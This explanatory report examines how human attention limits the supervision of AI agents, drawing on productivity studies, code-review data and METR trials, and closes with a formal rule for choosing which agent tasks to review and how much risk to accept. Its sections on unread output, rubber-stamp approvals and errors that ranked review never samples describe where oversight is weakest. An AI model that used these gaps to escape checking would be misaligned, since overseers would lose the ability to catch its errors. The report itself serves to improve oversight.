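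| Group | Time to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

A week has only 168 hours, so no engineer could read it all even without sleeping.

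One objection is that nobody needs to read everything a coding agent writes. Much of it is probably intermediate, such as commands, progress notes, and versions of a file that the agent later replaces. To check whether the work is right, a person can skip most of that and look at the final change and the test results.

The estimate also errs in the other direction, because it assumes 250 words a minute, a speed for reading ordinary prose, and checking is slower than reading. At that speed, the supervisor with 25 hours a week for agents could read about 6% of an engineer's weekly output. If careful checking takes four times as long as reading, the share falls to 1.5%, and even marketing staff would need 48 hours to check everything. The estimate is therefore good evidence that engineers leave most of their agents' text unread, but it does not show how much of it they should have read.

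The fraction of AI output that people read is probably falling. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee's output tokens rose at least tenfold in every job function between November 2025 and June 2026. The increase was 13-fold in legal roles and more than 50-fold among researchers. Part of this comes from the switch from chat to agents, which write much more per request. But a lawyer there would still have to read for 13 times as long to cover the same fraction as before.

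The study has some evidence on whether unread work causes harm. Wilmers and colleagues compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and directory. They found no statistically significant difference in how much of each the company deleted or reversed within 90 days. The comparison is sensible because it holds the employee and the part of the codebase fixed. But it detects only faults that someone noticed within those 90 days, and a team too busy to read its code may also be slow to notice its faults.

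### The growth of meta-work

Employees at Anthropic have partly stopped supervising agents one by one and started building systems to do it. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work, which includes writing standing instructions, building dashboards, specifying jobs for several agents at once and having one agent review another's work. Some write performance reviews for their agents. Meta-work grew from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

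These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how employees divide their working week. They leave out time an employee spends reading an agent's code without opening a session, but they include a full session when an employee asks Claude to build a dashboard and does something else while it works. Total agent use also grew over the period, so the number of meta-work sessions must have more than doubled.

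Meta-work, like the tool-building of Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, leaves fewer hours for individual tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 22% of a supervisor's 25 hours. The remaining 19.5 hours are enough for about 18 fully reviewed tasks instead of 23. To break even, the new tools would have to cut the attention each task needs from 66 minutes to about 51. That seems achievable for a tool that many people use for months, but if one engineer builds a dashboard and then abandons it, the hours spent building it are lost.

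### Whether agents raised output

Anthropic's engineers made five times as many code commits (saved changes to a body of code) per person as they had six months earlier. The company tripled in size over a year and its models improved, so agents need not be the whole cause. To isolate their effect, Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and compared them with 74 who had not yet done so. 华尔街见闻 describes the method as one with fixed effects for each person and each month, which amounts to fitting

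commits(i, t) = a(i) + m(t) + β·D(i, t) + error

Here a(i) is engineer i's usual level, m(t) is whatever affects everyone in month t, D(i, t) is 1 once the engineer has adopted an agent and 0 before, and β is the effect of adoption. If adopters went from 20 commits a month to 50 while the others went from 20 to 30, the general rise would account for 10 of the adopters' 30 extra commits, and β would be the remaining 20. The actual estimate of β was positive and statistically significant.

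The method removes permanent differences between engineers, so it doesn't matter if the adopters were always more productive. But other changes that happened when they adopted could still affect the result. An engineer who moves to a project with a lot of routine code has a reason to start using an agent, and would have made more commits anyway. Only assigning agents at random would rule this out. Commits are also a rough measure of work, since an agent may split the same work into more commits.

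Even a perfect estimate of β would not test the attention claim. It would show that agents raise output, which is a premise of the claim, but not whether more supervision would raise output further.

There is less evidence from other departments. Sales representatives closed more deals after they started using agents. One account executive estimated that Claude had taken over about 20% of routine work, such as drafting emails and updating customer records. Another employee used the time saved to hold 30% more client meetings rather than to supervise more agents.

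Anthropic sells the product it is studying. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) raised this about an earlier Anthropic report, noting that the company gains users and investors by presenting its technology as revolutionary. A finding that people are the bottleneck makes the agents look capable, because it suggests that they could do far more if people kept up. But Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the study, told Axios that human direction is more valuable on the most complex tasks because Claude tends to struggle most with them. On that account, supervisors are busy partly because the agents need help.

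The Codex study has the same weakness. OpenAI employees wrote it with outside academics, two of whom worked on it as paid contractors.

### The gap between OpenAI and its customers

Johnston and colleagues compared the use of Codex among people with personal accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's staff. Software classified the requests, so the researchers did not read the messages. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, but the three groups use Codex very differently.

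| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex (28 days) | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of their output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once (one week) | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved skill (one week) | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a recurring job, such as a team's rules for writing reports. Skills save supervisors from specifying the same job again, so they reduce s in the capacity formula. The share of all Codex users who used a skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June.

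More than 10% of Codex users had at least three agents running at once at some point in a week. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users reached five or more. Johnston and colleagues counted each person's highest number in the week, and agents had to overlap for only 30 seconds. Someone who ran five agents for one minute and none for the rest of the week would count as having reached five. The number a person usually runs at once must be lower, and the data don't show how well anyone supervised the agents at the peak.

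The tasks have grown as well. The share of personal users who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. An AI model estimated the times from the wording of the requests, in a 0.1% sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. People who send more requests are more likely to send at least one large one, so part of the growth may reflect heavier use.

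The opening request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users seem to hand over a big job first and then supervise it through smaller corrections. Usage logs of this kind don't record how long users spent reading the work or writing those corrections, which a forecast of supervision would need.

Johnston and colleagues argue that if a model's ability alone determined how much people used agents, use would be similar wherever that model was available. They attribute differences in use to conditions inside organisations, such as access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing results. OpenAI's staff have no limits on how much AI they use, and they share what they learn. The speed at which use grew there supports this view. In January, the legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April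 it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%, while the company was running training sessions on it.

The same gap counts against the view that attention is the limit. OpenAI's employees have the same hours in a day as everyone else. If a shortage of hours held back other firms, their staff should be running as many agents as they could handle, but two-thirds of business users never ran a second agent. For most of them, learning to use agents and getting access to the right files probably matter more than attention does.

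Attention may still be the limit at other firms. A single agent can fully occupy a person if it needs an answer every few minutes, and by the span formula, anyone whose interaction time is longer than the agent's neglect time can't keep two agents busy. OpenAI's staff may manage more because their skills and tools have shortened each interaction. If so, better organisation would be one way to relax the limit. Records of how long each interaction takes, inside and outside OpenAI, could settle this.

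### Attention costs in ordinary firms

Anthropic's 66 interviews at 58 companies give some idea of how this looks in firms that don't build AI. The companies, all in the United States, range from century-old manufacturers and law firms to start-ups. They reported few layoffs, but many were hiring less.

Agents also take up the time of some people who never asked for the work. Interviewees used the term "Claude grenades" for long AI-generated texts that enthusiastic users send to colleagues. One was seven pages of instructions for an IT team. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account of the interviews on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the sender's effort at a few seconds and the recipient's at more than ten minutes. At ten minutes each, a message to 30 colleagues takes up five hours. The capacity formula counts only the supervisor's own time, so it would leave out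 nearly all of the time such a message takes. Some recipients cope by not reading them, and one employee said so in a group chat.

Checking can also fall to whoever notices a problem. At one company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. People with no programming background have also built working software, which someone then has to maintain. A former airport operations manager made a vehicle tracker, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant made a program to monitor filtration. The operations director of a large law firm gave up the idea of a home-made recruitment dashboard after working out what maintaining it would involve.

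The interviews also suggest that time saved by AI may not become available for supervision. One executive found that employees were keeping quiet about how much time they saved because they wanted to spend their ten free hours a week walking the dog. They had reason to keep quiet, because the gains rarely went to employees. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and only 1% gave anyone more rest.

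Sixty-six interviews at companies that chose to buy Claude can't show how common any of this is, but they are still useful because the usage logs don't cover the colleague who has to read the seven pages.

### Measuring supervision instead of adoption

Most of the widely cited figures are about adoption. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Neither figure separates the time people spend checking agents' work from the time they merely have the tool open.

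Among the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, only a few come close to measuring supervision:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Agent-hours per employee hour | Adoption: how much agents run |
| Codex users, tokens and size of requests | Adoption: how much people delegate |
| Agents running at once | Peak number of agents, with or without supervision |
| Reading time for agents' output | Amount of text a person could check |
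| Share of session time spent waiting | Supervision, mixed with absence |
| Meta-work's share of sessions | Supervision, but only the part done with Claude |

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes more direct measures: how often people switch between tasks, how long they work without interruption and how long they need to pick up a task again. The last of these is the switching time that Cummings and Mitchell tried and failed to isolate. A count of total hours would miss much of the effect of agents, which may cut the time people spend writing code but break up the rest of their day with reviews and approvals. The paper also suggests dividing human attention by the number of changes that the team accepts as trustworthy, which would give something close to the average attention per task in the capacity formula.

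Such records could easily be used for surveillance, so the paper recommends aggregate data or voluntary reports where possible. In the 58-company interviews, some managers were already using AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask employees in real time why their efficiency had dropped. People who expect that question have little reason to report honestly how long they spend checking an agent's work.

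## How human review limits gains in software development

Software developers already keep some of the records that other supervisors lack. When someone proposes a change to shared code, the system stores the date, the reviewers' comments and the time the change is merged. Researchers using these records have found that after developers adopt agents, the amount of code increases far more than the amount of finished software. Human review may be one reason, but code also has to go through testing, coordination and release, and most of the studies can't separate the effect of review from the effects of these other steps.

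### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for machines with several processors, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time needed to deliver a change, and agents make it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so delivery takes 64% of the original time and is 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, delivery would be only 1.67 times as fast.

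Suppose review took 20% of the original delivery time and grows by half, because there is more code to read or because reviewers trust it less. Delivery then takes 74% of the old time, and the speedup falls to 1.35 times. If review time halved instead, the speedup would be 1.85 times, more than instant coding alone could achieve.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of development work. At 30%, doing that work ten times faster makes delivery only 1.37 times as fast. The shares vary between projects, and review may take a much smaller one in a large rewrite that existing tests can check.

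The law describes how long one change takes from start to finish. If the same people do every stage and can move freely between them, their weekly output rises by the same factor as the speed of a single change. If separate people write and review, output depends on the slower group. Take a team whose coders can finish 20 changes a week and whose reviewers can check 25. When coding becomes ten times faster, the coders can propose 200 changes a week, but the reviewers can still check only 25. Output rises by a quarter, and the queue grows by 175 changes every week until the coders slow down or the reviewers read less of each change.

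Nothing in the formula singles out review. The first answer would still be 1.56 if the other 60% of the time went on meetings.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, then interactive agents, then autonomous agents that return a finished pull request. The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

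| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

The last column shows only the autonomous agents' own output, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. These agents can't issue releases. Together, the three generations raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%.

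Developers chose when to adopt the tools and may have done so at the start of a busy period, so Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier date because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. They also ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of 23%. The effect of the agents is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

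To explain why the gains shrink, they treat each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort that people add to it. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by

growth = (θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily a stage depends on the material it receives, and σ measures how easily more of that material can replace human effort. The autocomplete figures fit best with θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. A σ this far below 1 means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

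Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula predicts that developers would change 1.54 times as many files, compared with a measured 1.51. Applying the formula to each of the four later stages in turn gives a 9% increase in releases, compared with a measured 10%. Even with unlimited code, the predicted increase is still only 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which more code alone could not have done in this model. As Demirer and colleagues suggest, these agents probably also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

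This is good evidence that something after coding limits output, but it doesn't show that review is the cause. Human effort in the model includes reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions, and the study didn't measure the time spent on any of them. The model also keeps that effort fixed, although developers who spend less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it.

Release counts are also an imperfect final measure, because a project that releases monthly may put three times as much into each release and still issue twelve a year. The increase was also clear only among people who adopted Claude Code, at 29%, and was close to zero for GitHub Copilot's interactive agent and for Codex.

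### The METR trials

A randomised trial avoids the problem of developers choosing when to adopt. The best-known trials come from METR, which tests what AI models can do. The first is now mainly of historical interest because it used tools from early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had averaged five years on their projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

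Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%. People can therefore think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down, which is a reason to be careful with surveys.

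Checking the AI's work explains only part of the slowdown. Screen recordings showed that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI wrote, and 4% waiting for it. Even with no reviewing or cleanup, the tasks would have taken about 8% longer than without AI (1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08). Becker and colleagues think the developers' deep knowledge of large, complex projects also contributed to the slowdown, since it left the AI little to add. The trial counted a developer's own time before and after a colleague reviewed the work, but not the colleague's time, so it provides little evidence about review queues.

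METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty range for each estimate extends to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the study missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

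Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was busy. That will be a problem for any study of people who supervise several agents, since one hour of the supervisor's time may be split among four tasks. METR is redesigning the study and considering shorter experiments and randomising by developer instead of by task.

### What lines and commits leave out

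Many studies count code rather than time people. AI can raise these counts without raising productivity, because it may write longer code that does the same thing or split one job into several pieces. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, even though the tasks took them longer.

Commits are a somewhat better measure than lines of code, because wordy code doesn't increase their number. Demirer and colleagues also checked whether developers had started splitting their work into smaller commits, and found that the average number of lines per commit hadn't fallen. But a commit may contain something nobody needed, so the fivefold rise in commits per engineer at Anthropic doesn't measure how much more valuable the engineers' work became.

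Commits also miss work that never changes the code. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what engineers' AI spending measures, found that people often used coding agents to explore, to work in unfamiliar code or to do jobs they would otherwise have put off. Only one of 44 respondents said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Some of this work is valuable, since an engineer who now understands a system may avoid a mistake later, but people presumably put off the jobs they thought least worth doing.

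Estimates differ widely even when researchers count similar things. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of 160,097 developers, estimated a 3.6% increase in code contributions. The study used data from before agents were common and didn't measure review.

Software delivers value only when someone uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have time to discover them. Faster code review would not help much in either case.

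### Review after agents arrive

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer nearly doubled, but only after ten months, and each reviewer then handled about twice as many as before. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than people did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

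This study separates review from coding, because it follows reviewers' workloads and comments as well as output. It doesn't separate out testing or release, and developers decided for themselves how much to use AI. Even so, it complicates the claim that attention limits output, because pull requests nearly doubled despite a shortage of reviewers. If the reviewers' hours stayed the same, each pull request got about half as much human attention as before, and the main effect of the shortage was less thorough checking. Overloaded reviewers would reduce output only by leaving changes waiting, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that they may either do this or approve changes quickly to clear their queue.

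For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The median respondent reviewed code for 6–10 hours a week, or 15–25% of a 40-hour week, close to the 20% in the Amdahl example. Of those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI wrote code, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and 56% said more effort now went into checking that a change solved the right problem.

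Developers who used AI to help with review found it no easier to keep up with the volume. AI review may save little time, or people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try it. Respondents found it more helpful when their organisation made time for review and when authors checked their own work before submitting it. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors get an AI review before a human one. This saves the reviewer time, but the author spends some of that time instead. The study is specifically about review, but it relies on self-reports, and only 9% of those invited took part.

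The most widely quoted figures on review come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. Measures of delivery for whole organisations, such as how often they released software, did not improve.

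If the 91% meant hours of reading per pull request, total review time would have nearly quadrupled, which is hard to believe without many new reviewers. The figure more likely includes time spent waiting. The data also don't separate the effect of review on delivery from the effects of testing or coordination, and the vendor has an interest in finding problems that its product can measure.

Public GitHub projects provide larger samples, but their records are hard to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month it covered. Projects also reviewed fewer of the agents' pull requests, although the gap was narrowing, so a fast merge may mean that nobody reviewed the change. Merge rates are also ambiguous, because a reviewer may accept a change because it is good or because there is no time to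 object. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), merge rates fluctuated over four quarters without a trend.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) used 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 to study what happened to code after it was merged. Projects later reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes, about half the rate for human ones. Agents' code was also less likely to contain signs of common security weaknesses. However, developers may have given the agents easier jobs, and a low reversal rate could mean either that reviewers caught the faults or that there were few to catch. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. That figure excludes later testing and release, but it also excludes the review itself, which may have been short.

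Some of the extra work falls on people who gain nothing from it. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55% of respondents said they had to deal with material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. Open-source projects are more exposed to this problem because strangers can submit changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 26% of surveyed reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

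Automated tests could relieve reviewers if code that passed them was good enough to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes to three projects from a well-known coding benchmark. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

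The maintainers were strict or inconsistent, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR scores the AI changes relative to that 68%. Of all these studies, this one separates review from testing most cleanly. It shows that reviewers apply standards that the tests don't check, but not how long reviewers take to apply them.

### Checking several steps at once

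If every check takes human time, another way to save time is to check less often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to an AI and check the result. The AI can also do several adjoining steps in a row, and the person then checks only the last one. If the result is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again, so the expected human time is

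time = c / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here c is the time needed to instruct the AI and check one attempt at the last step, and each q is the chance that the AI gets one step right. In one of their examples, the work has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI once | Chance AI succeeds | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
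| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A firm that considered each of the three steps separately would have a person do the first two and give only the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 units of human time. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds about 26% of the time and needs 3.9 attempts on average. Each attempt takes 4 units of human time, so the total is 15.6. AI is bad at the second step, and a person would do it faster, but stepping in there would break the chain, and the person would then have to do or check the time-consuming first step separately.

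The order of the steps therefore matters as well as how many of them AI can do. Suppose a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well (each takes 8 units by hand or 6 to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time) and two that suit it badly (6 by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success). If the two kinds alternate, the plan with the lowest total is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps come one after the other, a single check can cover both, and the total falls to 24.2. Similarly, an agent that writes code, tests it and prepares the pull request can save more than one that only writes code faster, because a person checks once at the end.

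Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in data on how people use Claude at work. People tend to give AI consecutive steps, and they are more likely to give it a particular kind of step when they also give it the adjacent ones. These findings fit the model, but they don't measure how much time people save.

The savings assume that the final check takes no longer for a long chain than for a single step. In the three-step example, the chain would lose its advantage over the separate steps if each check took about 9 units instead of 4. The model also assumes that the check catches every failure. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who has an AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and who checks only the draft. If the AI fetched the wrong data, the draft may still read well.

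## How much work to check and how much risk to accept

Supervisors who can't check everything have to choose which tasks to review, and they miss some errors even in those. The risk they accept is the expected loss from all the errors that get through, in both reviewed and unreviewed work.

### The checking rule

A review is worthwhile if it prevents more loss, on average, than the same time would be worth elsewhere. Let p be the chance that a task contains a serious error, d the chance that a review catches it, and L the loss if it goes through. A review then prevents an expected loss of p·d·L. If it takes t hours and an hour of attention is worth λ, the supervisor should review the task when

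p·d·L > λ·t

Dividing both sides by t gives p·d·L/t, the expected saving per hour of review. A supervisor with a fixed number of hours should rank tasks by this figure and review them from highest to lowest until the hours run out. If the hours have no other use, λ is the expected saving from one more hour of review, which depends on the next tasks in the ranking.

The size of the loss can matter more than the chance of error. If two reviews take equally long and are equally likely to catch an error, the reviewer should check a task with a 1% chance of losing $50,000 before one with a 10% chance of losing $300.

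In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar formula, which multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily someone could fix it and how much harm it could do, then divides by the cost of review. They prepared 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by the chance of error alone selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the source material, while the full formula selected about 102. But the full formula left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were often harder to fix. The main measure gave no credit for withholding an answer that nobody could fix, although that would also prevent the loss. In the checking rule, d should therefore count every way a review can prevent the loss.

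Ranking reviews by savings per hour can miss the best selection when reviews differ in length. Suppose a supervisor has one hour left and can spend 24 minutes on a review that saves $100 or the whole hour on one that saves $200. The shorter review ranks first because it saves $250 per hour, but doing it leaves too little time for the longer one, which saves more in total. Park and colleagues note that finding the best selection means solving what mathematicians call a knapsack problem. With many short reviews, ranking usually saves almost as much as the best selection.

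### A worked example

Suppose a supervisor sets aside 25 hours a week for review, enough for 50 reviews of half an hour each. The agents finish 100 tasks, each with a 2% chance of a serious error, and a review catches 70% of errors.

| Possible loss | Tasks | Saving per review | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10 | $700 | $1,400 |
| $5,000 | 40 | $70 | $140 |
| $500 | 50 | $7 | $14 |

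The 50 reviews are just enough for the two larger kinds of task. Without review, the expected loss would be $14,500. With these reviews, the accepted risk is $4,700. Only $500 of that comes from the unread tasks, and the other $4,200 comes from the 30% of errors that the reviewer misses.

Now suppose the agents finish 300 tasks in the same proportions. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, review capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more. The 50 reviews cover all 30 of the largest tasks, but only 20 of the 120 that could lose $5,000:

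- the 30 largest tasks, reviewed: $9,000
- 20 of the $5,000 tasks, reviewed: $600
- 100 of the $5,000 tasks, unread: $10,000
- 150 of the $500 tasks, unread: $1,500

Total accepted risk is $21,100, about 4.5 times as much as before. If the hours had tripled along with the tasks, accepted risk would also have tripled, to $14,100. The other $7,000 comes from the hundred $5,000 tasks that no longer get a review.

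One more hour of review used to save $14 and now saves $140. A firm that pays $60 an hour for supervision had no reason to buy more before, but would now want another 50 hours.

Better agents reduce the accepted risk, but not necessarily to its original level. Halving the error rate to 1% lowers it to $10,550, still more than twice the original $4,700. The error rate would have to fall to about 0.45% to offset the extra volume. More review alone would not be enough, because reviewing all 300 tasks would take 150 hours and still leave $13,050 of accepted risk.

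Whether the firm is worse off depends on whether it compares risk per task or total risk. Tripling the volume raises the accepted risk per task from $47 to $70, but halving the error rate then lowers it to $35. A firm that earns the same amount on every task is therefore better off. A firm that can afford only a certain loss each week has to consider the total accepted risk, which has more than doubled. Halving the error rate also halves what each review saves, which weakens the case for hiring reviewers.

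Supervisors may also have a better use for their time than review. In the earlier example with full review, an hour spent delegating more work was worth about $180. If the supervisor of the original 100 tasks could spend time that way, a half-hour review would be worthwhile only if it saved more than $90, as it would for just the ten largest tasks. Skipping review of the $5,000 tasks would raise accepted risk by $2,800, to $7,500, but free 20 hours worth $3,600. The supervisor should then accept the higher risk, provided the extra work carries little risk of its own.

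The example keeps d at 70% regardless of the amount of work, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests can make review reflexive.

### Full review, random samples and ranking by risk

The same figures can be used to compare ways of choosing what to review:

| Method | Hours, 100 tasks | Accepted risk | Hours, 300 tasks | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
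| No review | 0 | $14,500 | 0 | $43,500 |
| Random sample | 25 | $9,425 | 25 | $38,425 |
| Ranked by risk | 25 | $4,700 | 25 | $21,100 |
| Full review | 50 | $4,350 | 150 | $13,050 |

For 100 tasks, full review takes twice as long as ranking and reduces the risk by only another $350. A random sample takes the same 25 hours as ranking but leaves twice the risk, because half of its reviews go to tasks that could lose only $500.

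Ranking helps here because the possible losses differ so much. If every task had the same possible loss and the same chance of error, checking a random sample would work just as well. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) finds the same pattern in a related problem, where a firm uses human answers to correct AI predictions. Concentrating those answers on the harder tasks reduced total error substantially when difficulty varied, but made little difference otherwise.

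### Errors that predictable review never finds

Ranking requires an estimate of p, and the best evidence about p comes from checking. In the example, the supervisor never checks a $500 task, so the review records would not change if the agents' error rate on those tasks rose to 20%.

Tax authorities have this problem when they audit only the returns that look most suspicious, because those returns are a poor guide to the rest. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of audit selection at the US Internal Revenue Service, found that choosing even 10% of audits at random could reduce the resulting bias by a factor of more than 2.5. The worst cases may also be among those that nobody checks. In a simulation in *Hidden Tails* (2026), a decision rule chosen using the checked cases had an average loss of 0.64 in its worst checked cases, but 0.78 when the unchecked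 cases were included.

If the supervisor moves five of the 50 weekly reviews from $5,000 tasks to randomly chosen $500 tasks, accepted risk rises by $315. Over ten weeks, the supervisor would find about seven errors in the 50 random checks if the true error rate were 20%, but fewer than one if it were 2%, and would very probably notice the difference.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The AI system attaches a confidence score to each decision, and a person reviews every decision below a threshold and a random fraction γ of those above it. The aim is to miss no more than a chosen share α of errors. With purely random checks, a person would have to review 90% of all decisions to miss only 10% of errors.

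The threshold moves whenever a review finds an error. Suppose α is 10%, γ is 5% and the step size η is 0.01. An error found above the threshold raises it by 0.17, because each one found there stands for about 20 that nobody checked. An error found below the threshold lowers it by only 0.001. After n errors, the expected share that escaped differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

This holds even if the confidence scores are bad, although they then lead to more reviews. With these settings, the limit is 120/n, so it takes 1,200 errors to guarantee a result within ten percentage points of the target. The supervisor with 100 tasks a week has about two errors a week and would need more than 11 years to reach that number. The method may well do better than its guarantee, but it suits large volumes of similar decisions, such as screening chatbot responses. It also assumes that the reviewer is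 always right, that every review takes the same amount of work and that every error is equally serious.

Supervisors need to check random answers above the confidence threshold because AI models can be confidently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model chose the same wrong answer, their average confidence was about 0.85 and 0.78. The sample is small, but a supervisor who reviewed only low-confidence answers would probably have missed many of these errors.

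### Shared errors and spreading harm

The checking rule adds up the risks of separate tasks. The total is still the correct expected loss if errors tend to occur together, but a bad week can be much worse. Suppose nobody reviews the forty $5,000 tasks. Their expected loss is $4,000 whether the errors are independent or all come from one fault. Three failures in a week would be unusual if the errors were independent, whereas a shared fault creates a 2% chance that all forty tasks fail and the firm loses $200,000.

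Shared faults can also make sampling more effective. If all forty tasks have the same fault and each review has an independent 70% chance of catching it, three reviews have a 97% chance of catching it. The supervisor can then stop the other 37 tasks. The rule doesn't account for this benefit because it values each review separately. But if the reviewer misses the fault for the same reason every time, reviewing all forty is no better than reviewing one.

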